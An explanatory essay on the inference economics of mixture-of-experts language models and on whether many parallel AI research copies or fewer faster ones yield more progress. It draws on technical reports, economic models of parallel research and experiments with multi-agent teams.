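In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters that uses only 32.6 billion of them to compute any one token. K2 therefore needs as much memory as a very large model but only as much arithmetic per token as a small one. This design, called a *mixture of experts*, is now standard among leading open models. The cost of a larger model therefore depends on whether its total or its active parameter count has grown.

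### Routing tokens to experts

Each layer of a language model has an attention block, in which a token draws on the tokens before it, and a feedforward block, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feedforward block with many smaller ones, the *experts*. For each token, a small *router* scores every expert, and only the highest-scoring ones process the token. The layer then adds up their results, weighted by the scores. According to the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), all but one of K2's 61 layers have 384 experts and send each token to eight of them. Each of these layers also has a *shared* expert, which processes every token.

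A router can send most tokens to the same few experts, which leaves the others undertrained. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) counter this in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* by adding a correction to each expert's score and updating it after every training step, so that underused experts receive more tokens.

Developers have been adding experts much faster than active parameters. *MoRE* (2026) lists the configurations of several open models, starting with Mixtral 8x22B from 2024, which had only eight large experts per layer. The Korean model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) has 256 experts per layer, up from 192 in its predecessor, with the same number of active parameters. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives the figures for Kimi K3, whose parameters Moonshot AI published in July 2026. The design suits both large and fairly small models, such as Mistral AI's *Mistral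 Large 3* (2025) and *Mistral Small 4*. Mistral Large 4 has since replaced Mistral Large 3.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total ÷ active | Active experts per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 141 billion | 39 billion | 3.6 | 2 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 | 8 of 256 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 32 | 8 of 384 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 16 | not stated |
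| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6 billion | 20 | 4 of 128 |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 21 | 8 of 256 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 | 16 of 896 |

### What the chips compute and what they read

Let S be the number of experts in a layer divided by the number that process each token. Let F be the parameters of all the routed experts together and A all the other parameters, including the shared expert. Erdil gives two formulas, which in this notation are

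active parameters = A + F/S

parameters read per pass = A + F · (1 − (1 − 1/S)^b)

where b is the batch size. The arithmetic for a token is two operations per active parameter, as for a dense model. The second formula follows from asking how often an expert sits out a whole pass. One copy's token misses a given expert with probability 1 − 1/S, so all b copies miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^b, and the chips have to read the expert in every other case. This assumes that the router spreads tokens evenly and that copies' choices are independent of one another, which real routing satisfies only roughly.

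If S = 16, a single copy uses 1/16 of the expert weights, or 6.25 percent. Two copies together use about 12 percent, since they mostly use different experts. With 64 copies, the fraction of expert weights that no copy uses is (15/16)^64, or 0.016, so the chips read 98.4 percent of the expert weights in every pass. That is about 1.5 percent per copy, which is only a fourfold reduction from a copy running alone. In a dense model, sharing a pass among 64 copies would cut the reading per copy by a factor of 64.

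In a mixture-of-experts model, a second copy therefore adds time to each step, whereas it added almost none for Llama 3 8B on one H100. Sharing starts to help only when the batch is well above S. Each copy also needs much less arithmetic, so the critical batch size, at which arithmetic takes as long as reading, is multiplied by the ratio of total to active parameters. For K2 on H100s, that is 303 times 32, or about 9,700 copies.

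In practice, the KV caches limit a provider long before that, to fewer than 1,000 users per rack of 72 chips by Epoch AI's estimates. Long texts also add arithmetic that the active-parameter formula leaves out, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. For this reason, K2's developers halved the number of parallel attention units, or *heads*, to 64. At 128,000 tokens, keeping 128 heads would have raised the model's arithmetic per token by 83 percent. For a laboratory whose agents work with long texts, K2 therefore needs somewhat more arithmetic per token than its 32.6 billion active parameters suggest.

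### One copy or a thousand

K2's published sizes imply that F is about 1,029 billion and A about 11 billion. The table applies the second formula to these numbers, assuming one byte per parameter and chips that read 8 TB per second. It also includes a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per pass, which Epoch AI fitted to benchmark runs of a later version of K2. It ignores KV caches, arithmetic and the volume of data that the chips exchange.

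| Copies per pass | Expert weights read | GB read per pass | GB read per copy | Tokens per second per copy, 8 chips | Tokens per second per copy, 72 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 33 | 33 | 182 | 198 |
| 16 | 29% | 305 | 19 | 102 | 181 |
| 64 | 74% | 773 | 12 | 59 | 158 |
| 256 | 99.5% | 1,035 | 4.0 | 47 | 147 |
| 1,024 | 100% | 1,040 | 1.0 | 47 | 147 |

On eight chips, a larger batch slows every copy badly, because the chips read more of the one-terabyte model for each token. On 72 chips, reading the whole model takes under 2 milliseconds, and the fixed delay matters more. Running one copy on a rack instead of 1,024 would make that copy 35 percent faster but use 760 times as much chip time per token. To run each copy at 147 tokens per second on eight chips, a provider could serve only about five copies at a time.

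This is the main reason to expect mixture-of-experts models to favor many copies at moderate speed over a few very fast ones. The penalty depends on the delay, though. If better software cut the delay from 5 milliseconds to 1, a lone copy on the rack would run 2.7 times as fast as each of 1,024 copies, but use 385 times as much chip time per token. That would still be very inefficient, but the laboratory would at least gain some speed.

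Erdil's full model, which does include communication, arithmetic and caches, supports the same conclusion. In that model, DeepSeek-V3 on H100s with speculative decoding reaches a good compromise between speed and cost when 54 chips run 247 copies at 116 tokens per second each. The maximum speed is 215 tokens per second, with one copy on 14 chips. That is less than twice as fast but takes about 35 times as much chip time per token, so the speed cost exponent η is about 5.7 over that range.

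However, a lone copy of DeepSeek-V3 reads only its active experts, so in Erdil's model it is faster than a lone copy of Llama 3 70B (189 tokens per second), a dense model with about a tenth of the parameters. A laboratory that needs one very fast and capable copy is better off with a sparse model than with a dense one of similar quality. The penalty for shrinking the batch is also steep only when the batch is large. In the table, cutting the batch from 256 copies to 64 triples the reading per copy, whereas cutting it from 16 to one less than doubles it. This may be part of why TileRT, the program that serves one request at a time, had only a third less throughput than a conventional setup with 12 users, since both were already far from the most efficient batch size.

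### Spreading experts over linked chips

Reading a trillion parameters quickly takes many chips. Mixture-of-experts models are easy to spread over them because a provider can put different experts on different chips, a method called *expert parallelism*. After the attention block, each chip sends each token's intermediate result to the chips that hold the experts chosen for that token, and those chips send their outputs back.

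Erdil explains why spreading experts across more chips adds little communication. A token travels to at most as many chips as it has active experts. K2's tokens go to at most eight chips whether the model is on 16 chips or 384, so the data sent per token stops growing. When matrices are sliced across chips instead, the traffic keeps rising with the number of chips.

The bandwidth between chips can also limit how fast a model runs. K2 represents a token as 7,168 numbers, so at two bytes per number, sending it to eight experts and back in each of 60 layers moves up to about 14 MB. In Erdil's figures, an H100 can send 450 GB per second to chips in the same eight-chip server but only 50 GB per second to other servers. Each chip could therefore handle at most about 33,000 tokens per second if all the traffic stayed inside the server, and about 3,600 if all of it had to leave. SemiAnalysis measured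 about 10,000 tokens per second per chip with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a 72-chip rack, a rate that a model of K2's dimensions could not reach over the slower links. A provider can reduce the traffic by placing experts that often work on the same tokens on the same chip.

The clearest measurement of how much the links help is SemiAnalysis's comparison of two systems running DeepSeek R1. At 125 tokens per second per user, a 72-chip rack produced 4.4 times as many tokens per chip as an eight-chip server. The throughput figures imply about 2,400 simultaneous users on the rack and 60 on the server. R1 has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, for which S is 32. If each system ran a single instance, the server would therefore read 85 percent of the expert weights in every pass and divide that reading among only 60 users, so each user's share would be 34 times as large as on the rack. The measured gap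 is far smaller, presumably because the rack runs into other limits, such as arithmetic, KV caches and messages between chips.

Those messages can take up most of the time if the network is badly arranged. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control on MoE* (2026) simulated Kimi K3 on 192 combinations of network layout, ways of dividing the model and rules for handling congestion. On average, communication took up 89 percent of the total time. The fastest combination finished in 0.23 seconds and the slowest in 3.55, so the average includes some very poor setups. A simulation is weaker evidence than a benchmark, but a fifteenfold spread suggests that two laboratories with the same chips and model could run very different numbers of AI researchers.

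Based on the R1 measurements, a laboratory with 1,000 chips could run about 33,000 copies at 125 tokens per second if the chips are in linked racks, and 7,500 if they are in separate servers. The measurements also mean that a small team uses the hardware inefficiently, because a rack that holds K2 is occupied whether it serves 16 copies or 1,024.

The batch needs many copies, but they don't all have to be researchers. A laboratory that sells access to the same model can serve its own agents and its customers in the same pass, so each token its agents generate takes little compute even if there are few agents. This doesn't work for an unreleased model, which is probably the one the laboratory most wants to use for research. The laboratory has to fill that model's batches itself.

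### How much quality extra experts add

Adding experts raises a model's total parameters but not its arithmetic per token. Developers usually measure the benefit by the *loss*, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. K2's developers trained small models that all used eight routed experts per token but had different numbers to choose from. To reach the same loss as a model with S = 48, a model with S = 8 needed 1.69 times as much training compute, one with S = 16 needed 1.39 times as much, and one with S = 32 needed 1.15 times as much. Each doubling of the number of experts from S = 8 to S = 32 therefore saved 17 or 18 percent of the training compute, and the gain showed no sign of shrinking up to S = 48. The developers also tested S = 64 but chose 48 because sparser models are more complicated to run.

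The gain is modest for the memory it takes. Under the standard recipe, in which model size grows with the square root of training compute, 1.69 times the compute would go into a model with 1.3 times the parameters. Six times as many experts therefore gave about the same gain as 30 percent more active parameters trained on 30 percent more text. The extra experts add no arithmetic, so they may well be the more efficient choice on a large, well-filled rack, but they are likely to be the less efficient one in a small batch.

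Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found the same trend over a wider range. As they raised the number of experts from 2 to 256 at constant compute per token, the loss kept falling, though each increase helped less than the last. The advantage over dense models grew with the training budget. As a check, they trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active and 17.5 billion total parameters. It slightly outperformed a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same text, with less than a seventh of the compute, but needed nearly three times as much memory. Making experts smaller and more numerous also lowered the loss at first, but going further raised it again.

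A mixture-of-experts model's performance may depend more on its total parameters than on its active ones. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) found that total parameters alone accounted for 93 percent of the variation in performance among its models, and active parameters alone for 64 percent. But its fitted law also predicts that activating more experts improves performance at a given total size.

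Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, found a clearer limit to sparsity. Sparser models always reached a lower loss for the same training compute when total size could grow freely. But when total size was fixed, as it has to be for a laboratory with limited memory, greater sparsity meant fewer active parameters, and beyond some point the loss got worse. Sparser models also did worse on reading comprehension than denser ones with the same loss. Abnar and colleagues suspect this is because sparse models use less compute per token, and found that step-by-step reasoning helped them more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. Loss may therefore overstate how well sparse models would do as researchers, since research probably depends on reasoning more than most text does. A sparse copy may need to write more tokens to make up for using less compute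 on each.

Hardware also limits how sparse a model should be. Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon fitted a scaling law to sparse models with up to 79 billion total parameters, and for a fixed amount of arithmetic the best model was always the sparsest one in their data. They estimated that on 512 GPUs the sparsest design would take 1.70 times as long to train per unit of arithmetic as the densest, and that splitting the experts more finely would raise the time by a factor of up to 2.66. With 32 GPUs and five days to train, the best model was less sparse than the scaling law alone predicted.

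These results concern training, but serving has similar overheads. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists them as more work for the router, more expert weights to read, more traffic between chips, and calculations too small to run efficiently. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) mentions reports that communication overhead often determines how sparse a large deployment can be.

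Moonshot AI's choices suggest that developers are doing more than adding experts. From K2 to K3, total parameters grew by a factor of 2.7 and active parameters by 3.2. A laboratory that moves its AI researchers from K2 to K3 therefore needs 2.7 times the memory for the model and about three times the arithmetic per token.

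## Why a thousand copies do less than a thousand times the work of one

A mixture-of-experts model takes the least compute per token when hundreds of copies share each forward pass, so large teams of AI researchers use the hardware more efficiently. But a laboratory benefits only if the extra copies add research, and the thousandth usually adds less than the first.

Economists and AI forecasters often describe this loss with a power law:

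research output = k · N^λ

Here k is the output of one copy and λ is the *parallel exponent*. If λ is 1, a thousand copies do a thousand times the work of one. If λ is 0.5, output grows with the square root of the number of copies, as in the earlier comparison between 20,000 standard copies and 2,500 fast ones.

As long as a copy never waits for an experiment, doubling its speed doubles its output. N copies then do as much work as one copy running N^λ times as fast. At λ = 0.4, for example, 50 copies do as much work as one copy running about five times as fast.

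| λ | Speed at which one copy equals 50 copies | Speed at which one copy equals 1,000 copies | Standard copies that equal one copy at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.2× | 4× | 32 |
| 0.4 | 4.8× | 16× | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 7.1× | 32× | 4 |
| 0.55 | 8.6× | 45× | 3.5 |
| 0.75 | 19× | 178× | 2.5 |
| 1 | 50× | 1,000× | 2 |

Under the power law, multiplying the number of copies by ten raises output by the same factor whether the team starts with one copy or 100,000. That is hard to believe over such a wide range, and much of the disagreement about λ comes from people having different ranges of team size in mind.

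### Where the losses come from

Copies that don't coordinate may do the same work twice. *Coordination frictions and economic growth* (Gabrovski, 2023) models firms that each choose one of a limited number of projects without knowing what the others choose. Some projects then go undone, and the economy grows more slowly. The same can happen inside a laboratory. If there are 1,000 promising ideas and each copy picks one at random, 100 copies cover about 95 ideas, 1,000 copies cover about 632, and 10,000 copies cover nearly all of them. The last tenfold increase in copies covers only 58 percent more ideas. A laboratory can avoid this duplication by assigning ideas to copies. Output then rises in proportion to the number of copies up to 1,000 and doesn't rise after that.

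Some overlap is useful, because attempts can fail. The Harvard economist Scherer found that more approaches to the same goal are worth pursuing at once when the benefits are larger and when each approach is less likely to succeed. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem, ten independent copies have a 9.6 percent chance, 100 have a 63 percent chance, and 1,000 are almost certain to solve it. Ten copies are nearly ten times as likely to succeed as one, while going from 100 to 1,000 improves the chance by a factor of only 1.6. Scherer also found that combining parallel attempts with successive ones raises profits, but that allowing more than two successive rounds adds little, so a laboratory choosing among rival approaches may not need many rounds.

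Other work has to happen in order. Suppose a project takes 1,000 steps, and the longest chain in which each step needs the previous result is 50 steps. The project takes at least as long as that chain, so no team of standard copies, however large, can finish it more than 20 times as fast as one copy. For a team of 1,000, a 20-fold gain corresponds to a λ of 0.43. Forecasters disagree about whether AI research is limited by such chains or offers enough parallel routes that a laboratory can use extra resources to get around any slow step.

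Copies that cooperate also have to share their findings. If 1,000 copies each write a 200-token summary and read everyone else's, each reads about 200,000 tokens, twice the median input that Xie and colleagues found for coding agents. A few copies could act as managers and pass on only what matters, but then the others sometimes have to wait for a manager's decision.

Finally, copies of one model tend to miss the same things. The 1,000 copies in the earlier example almost always succeed because their failures are independent. But if half of such problems depend on an idea that the model never proposes, no number of copies will solve more than half of them.

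Whether a laboratory should choose more copies or faster ones depends on which of these causes matters most. A faster copy finishes a chain of dependent steps sooner, has fewer other copies to keep informed, and can remember which ideas it has already tried. But it has the same blind spots as a slower copy of the same model. If shared blind spots explain most of the loss, more speed would not help, and the laboratory would do better to use a different model for some of the work.

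### Estimates of the exponent

Economists call the loss from parallel research the *stepping on toes* effect. Growth models often set λ to 1 or 0.75, but historical data can't pin it down well, because ideas also get harder to find as technology advances. A common model combines the two effects:

rate of progress ∝ N^λ / A^β

where A is the level of technology and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers grows by a steady 4 percent a year and technology by 2 percent, then λ must be half of β. A λ of 1 with a β of 2 fits this history exactly as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1. Yet doubling the number of researchers today would double the rate of progress in the first case and raise it by only 41 percent in the second.

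Forecasts of AI progress tend to use lower values. The AI Futures Model, a forecast of how automated research would speed up AI development, uses 0.5. One forecaster gives a median of 0.4 but concedes there is little evidence, and believes that others see some support for values as low as 0.2. The 0.4 seems to come from studies of software engineering, where managers have long known that adding people to a project speeds it up less than proportionally.

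Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to such low values when they apply to the whole range from one researcher to a large company. At λ = 0.4, 1,000 researchers of average skill at OpenAI would do no more than one average researcher working 16 times as fast. He finds this implausible, though he thinks OpenAI's best researcher might just be able to compete with the rest of the company at that speed. At λ = 0.2, one average researcher would need to work only four times as fast to match the 1,000. Greenblatt finds 0.4 much more reasonable for changes near the current size of a laboratory, where it implies that 1,000 researchers equal 100 working 2.5 times as fast. His median estimate of λ for such changes is about 0.55.

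These numbers are judgments about thought experiments, and people may not be judging the same quantity. As Greenblatt suspected, a λ of 0.4 might include the effect of limited experiment compute as well as the loss from working in parallel. Suppose that, with experiment compute fixed, output is proportional to (N^λ · s)^0.73, where N is the number of copies and s is the speed of each. If λ is 0.55, output grows with N to the power 0.4, so someone who looked only at the size of the team would report 0.4. But the shortage of chips for experiments reduces the gain from both more copies and faster ones, so the choice between them still depends on 0.55. Taking 0.4 as λ would make speed look better than it is.

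In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a laboratory with the same total compute as current ones but fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this laboratory to make much less progress should also expect one with many fast AI researchers to make much more. In their example, the automated laboratory has 50 times as many workers, each 50 times as fast and more capable. Even if λ is 0.4, so that the larger workforce is equivalent to only about a fivefold gain in speed, the 50-fold gain in actual speed remains.

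The comparison is useful because people have better intuitions about losing colleagues than about gaining 200,000 of them. But it works only if the effects of losing and gaining researchers are roughly symmetrical. If a laboratory already has about as many researchers as it can use, cutting their number would slow it a great deal, while adding more would do little.

### The case for speed over numbers

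In December 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that faster researchers must be worth at least as much as more numerous ones. He made the argument in a comment on his essay "Underconstrained Abstractions", during a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson. If the researchers are programs and new chips are a hundred times as fast, a laboratory can run the same researchers a hundred times as fast, run a hundred times as many, or choose any mix. Since it will choose the mix that yields the most progress, the benefit must be at least as large as that of speeding up time a hundredfold.

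He expects the fast option to win because science proceeds in rounds, in which researchers pick the best ideas so far and build on them. More time allows more rounds, whereas more people mostly improve the best idea within a round. If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 ideas is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above it. If only the best idea in each round counts, 100 researchers working ten times as fast gain about 25 standard deviations over ten rounds, nearly eight times as much as 1,000 researchers gain in the same time from one round.

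The result depends on how the quality of ideas is distributed, and in the same essay Yudkowsky suggested that it might follow either a normal distribution or a power law. Under a power law, a few ideas are vastly better than the rest, so searching more widely helps more. If the share of ideas better than x falls as 1/x², the expected quality of the best idea grows with the square root of the number of researchers, a λ of 0.5. Under the normal distribution, going from 100 to 1,000 researchers improves the best idea by only 29 percent, a λ of about 0.11. Adding researchers also helps more than in either calculation if they can combine several good ideas from the same round.

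Hanson had argued that the simplest economic models use a single quantity of labor, which combines the number of workers with their hours, speed and training. A model of speed alone therefore assumes that everything else stays constant. After Yudkowsky's comment, Hanson granted that research could reasonably use a different function to relate the total quantity of labor to workers' speed. He thus conceded that speed may count differently from the number of workers, but did not say by how much. Yudkowsky had complained that Hanson's 1998 model of an economy with machine workers did not consider minds faster than human ones.

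The next day, Yudkowsky gave a more explicit example: ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. Both groups put in 10,000 researcher-years, so this claim is just that λ is below 1. But he also warned that better-designed, larger, faster and more numerous minds all scale differently from one another. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) expects improvements in the algorithms of thought to matter more than speed, and observes that the species that dominates the planet is not the one with the fastest neurons.

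The argument is valid, but it assumes that the new chips can run one researcher a hundred times as fast. A laboratory that buys a hundred times as many H100s can run a hundred times as many copies, but each copy is still limited to the top speed that Erdil calculated, which rises only slowly with memory bandwidth. Growth in a laboratory's compute therefore mostly lets it run more copies. The example also assumes that the researchers' tools speed up along with them, and an AI researcher's experiments may not.

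Yudkowsky's argument still limits λ to at most 1, because one copy running at N times the speed can do anything that N slower copies can.

### A ceiling on useful copies

Under the power law, a laboratory with enough copies could make progress as fast as it liked at any λ above zero. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this is implausible. He points out that a firm that doubles everything it uses to make a product can at least make the same thing twice, but a laboratory gains almost nothing from making the same discovery twice, since any number of people can use an idea once it exists. Extra researchers speed up progress only if the laboratory can divide the research into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

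Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. However many engineers there are, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to identify possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulation of the production line might let them test many changes at once, but with today's tools, hiring more engineers can't eliminate the time these steps take. Trammell doesn't think this limit is permanent, because better tools, including better robots, might later let engineers rebuild the factory much more quickly.

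He therefore adds a quantity that he calls *parallelization technology*, the means of dividing, coordinating and recombining research. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate the work of many AI agents on one project, are an example. The rule is

effective research input = min(R, P)

where R is the raw research input, including the number of researchers, and P is the amount that current parallelization technology can put to use. While R is smaller than P, more researchers speed up progress, as in the usual models. Once R exceeds P, adding more does nothing until P rises.

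A constant λ estimated at today's scale could then be badly wrong for a much larger workforce. Dean forecasts 300,000 copies for early 2027. At a λ of 0.55, they would do 23 times the research of 1,000 copies of the same speed and quality. But if the laboratory could coordinate at most 10,000 copies, and the power law held up to that point, those 10,000 would do only 3.5 times as much as the 1,000. The other 290,000 would add nothing, and the laboratory could use their compute to make the 10,000 faster or to run a larger model.

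Trammell is mainly interested in whether automated AI research would lead to an *intelligence explosion*, in which better algorithms let the same compute run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms, and so on. Models of this process usually ask whether the number of researchers grows fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In Trammell's model, the answer also depends on how fast P grows:

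- If P grows at least as fast as research inputs, the usual result holds.
- If P grows more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

Suppose each round of progress raises the technological frontier by 50 percent and doubles the number of copies that the same compute can run. To keep the same pace, effective research input also has to rise by 50 percent per round. The three cases below assume that the first round takes 12 months.

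| Growth of P per round | Second round | First ten rounds together |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent or more | 9 months | 45 months |
| 70 percent | 10.6 months | 73 months |
| 50 percent | 12 months | 120 months |

We can't tell from past data on AI progress which case applies. If algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, Trammell's model, like the usual ones, gives no explosion on fixed inputs. If algorithms have improved faster, the outcome depends on P, which researchers have hardly studied. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually held back progress more than a lack of means to coordinate them. If so, P has rarely been the limit, and we have little historical evidence of where the ceiling is. A ceiling of 10,000 copies would greatly affect laboratories' choices in 2027, but a ceiling of a billion would not affect them. Trammell still expects that automating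 research will probably lead to a technological explosion, and doesn't claim these limits will necessarily delay it.

### AI copies as colleagues

Trammell argues that AI research faces limits like a factory's, because no laboratory could run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, far too many to store. Real experiments also contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but only technical advances such as faster chips can shorten each one.

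Coordination may be easier for AI copies than for people. New copies can start with the same parameters and the same text in context, so they don't need years of education or an introduction to the project. They can share code, experiment records and results in a form other copies can read directly. Trammell thinks switching from human to AI researchers could therefore cause a large one-time increase in how many can work together. Estimates of λ from human teams might then be too low for AI teams. But copies would still have to divide up the promising directions, avoid repeating one another's plans and combine their results, and a large enough population would eventually reach the new limit on how many can work together. Raising that limit again is a research problem, with the same limits on parallel work as any other.

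Trammell also expects that AI models won't leave to join or start a competitor, and some models of economic growth suggest this would speed up progress a great deal. This benefit of automation doesn't help a laboratory choose between more copies and faster ones, because it applies to both.

The main disadvantage of AI copies is that they think too much alike. Trammell writes that even if every copy of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, their biases would be strongly correlated, and that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr together. He doesn't expect this to last, because developers can alter a neural network far more easily than a human brain. Training copies in different ways, or letting them keep learning from different experience, should eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

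Trammell proposes testing how many AI researchers can work together by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Historical data mix the loss from working in parallel with the growing difficulty of the problem, and the experiment would have to separate the two. It could also show whether better coordination tools let more agents work together before extra ones stop helping.

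## What experiments with parallel agents show

Researchers have already run experiments close to the one Trammell proposes, and the results imply values of λ from almost zero to above one. Much of the spread depends on whether one measures the number of experiments that agents finish or the improvement in their best result.

### Agents and hours in AIRA2

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) varied both the number of agents and the time they had. Its system, built at Meta, enters past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. A central program keeps every solution so far. Whenever an agent is free, the program gives it a high-scoring solution to improve, or sometimes two to combine. The agent writes and runs code until it has a new solution, which the program scores on data the agent can't see. Each agent has its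 own H200 GPU and never waits for the others.

N is the number of agents (1, 2, 4 or 8) and t is the number of hours they work, up to 72. P is the percentile that a solution would have reached among the human competitors, averaged over 30 competitions with three runs each. The results below are for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and have standard errors of about 3.5 points.

| Agents | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
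|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 that don't share solutions | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted this formula to the agents that share solutions:

P = 100·g / (g + 1)

g = α · log(γt + 1) · log(βN + 1)

The first line only keeps P below 100. The fitted values are α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854, which reproduce the measured scores if the logarithms are in base 10. The formula accounts for 98 percent of the variation.

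Now suppose a laboratory has a fixed budget of C GPU-hours, so that N·t = C. P rises whenever g does, so the best N is the one that maximizes

log(γC/N + 1) · log(βN + 1)

Write x for βN and y for γC/N. Their product is βγC, which doesn't depend on N, so adding agents raises x and lowers y by the same factor. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(1 + 1/x) · log(1 + x) = (1 + 1/y) · log(1 + y)

Both sides are the same function, and it rises steadily, so they can be equal only if x = y. Then βN = γC/N, and

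N* = √(γC/β)

t* = √(βC/γ)

The best number of agents and the best running time both grow with the square root of the budget. With the fitted values, 100 GPU-hours should go to about seven agents for 14 hours, and 400 GPU-hours to about 14 agents for 28 hours.

### How far to trust the formula

The square-root rule comes mostly from the shape of the formula Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose, in which agents and hours both have diminishing returns, modeled with the same kind of logarithm. They fitted only γ and β to the data. A formula in which extra agents stop helping at some point would give a different rule, and eight agents are too few to tell the two formulas apart.

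The predicted optimum is also very flat. The table shows what the formula predicts for 576 GPU-hours, the largest budget in the experiment.

| Agents | Hours each | Predicted percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 576 | 70.4 |
| 4 | 144 | 76.7 |
| 8 | 72 | 78.0 |
| 18 (the optimum) | 32 | 78.5 |
| 72 | 8 | 76.9 |

The predicted score for any team of 4 to 72 agents is within two points of the best predicted score, a gap smaller than the standard error of the measurements. Even within the tested range, the formula seems to overestimate the scores of large teams. It predicts that eight agents will outscore four by about 4 points after both 24 and 72 hours, but the measured differences were 0.6 and −0.5 points.

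The best split also depends on the model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Hambardzumyan and colleagues kept β unchanged, fitted the other two parameters to runs with one and two agents, and predicted the eight-agent scores with a typical error of 3.6 points. The fitted γ was 0.481, which lowers the best number of agents for 576 GPU-hours from 18 to 8.

Far outside the range, the formula gives implausible results. The best t is always about 1.8 hours multiplied by the number of agents, so a team of 10,000 would have to work on a single competition for more than two years. The formula also has a large enough team approaching a perfect score, but in a competition on detecting toxic comments, eight agents only moved from the 8.1st percentile after three hours to the 8.4th after 72. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say their preference for parallel work is specific to their system.

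### The λ that AIRA2 implies

λ can be read from the time that extra agents save. One agent needed 72 hours to reach its final score, and by the formula eight agents would need 4.3 hours. That is nearly 17 times as fast, which implies a λ of about 1.35. Parallel work alone can't push λ above 1, so the lone agent probably searched badly. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that it got stuck improving a few similar solutions, while eight agents explored more varied ones.

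The eight agents that didn't share solutions reached the lone agent's final level in about nine hours, an eighth of the time it had taken, and then hardly improved. Their λ was therefore about 1 up to that level and close to 0 beyond it. For agents that did share solutions, the measurements are too noisy to distinguish a λ of 0 from a λ of 1 when going from four agents to eight.

These results are limited evidence about how to divide inference compute, for two reasons. Each added agent came with its own GPU, so raising N increased experiment compute as well as inference. Also, an agent given twice as many hours can finish twice as many training runs, but one that writes twice as fast still has to wait for each run. The optimum is therefore a split of GPUs between more agents and more hours per agent, which is a different choice from running more copies or faster ones.

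### One agent against several at the same cost

Other experiments hold the total number of tokens fixed. If three agents split one agent's tokens, each can think only a third as much. The team matches the lone agent if λ is 1 and does worse if λ is lower.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It covers four kinds of team: agents that work separately, agents that debate with one another, agents that report to a coordinator, and agents that do both of the last two. The table gives the lone agent's success rate and the relative change in that rate with the best and worst kinds of team.

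| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Workbench | office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft | crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

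The financial questions divide well between agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while a second searches company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. The crafting tasks don't divide this way. A lone agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item. In one team, the first agent looked up the recipe, the second checked an inventory that all of them could already see, and only the third agent's work was necessary.

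Averaged over all benchmarks, teams did 0.3 percent worse than one agent. Teams rarely helped when a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time, and this result held up best in the statistical checks. In a test with up to nine agents, the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

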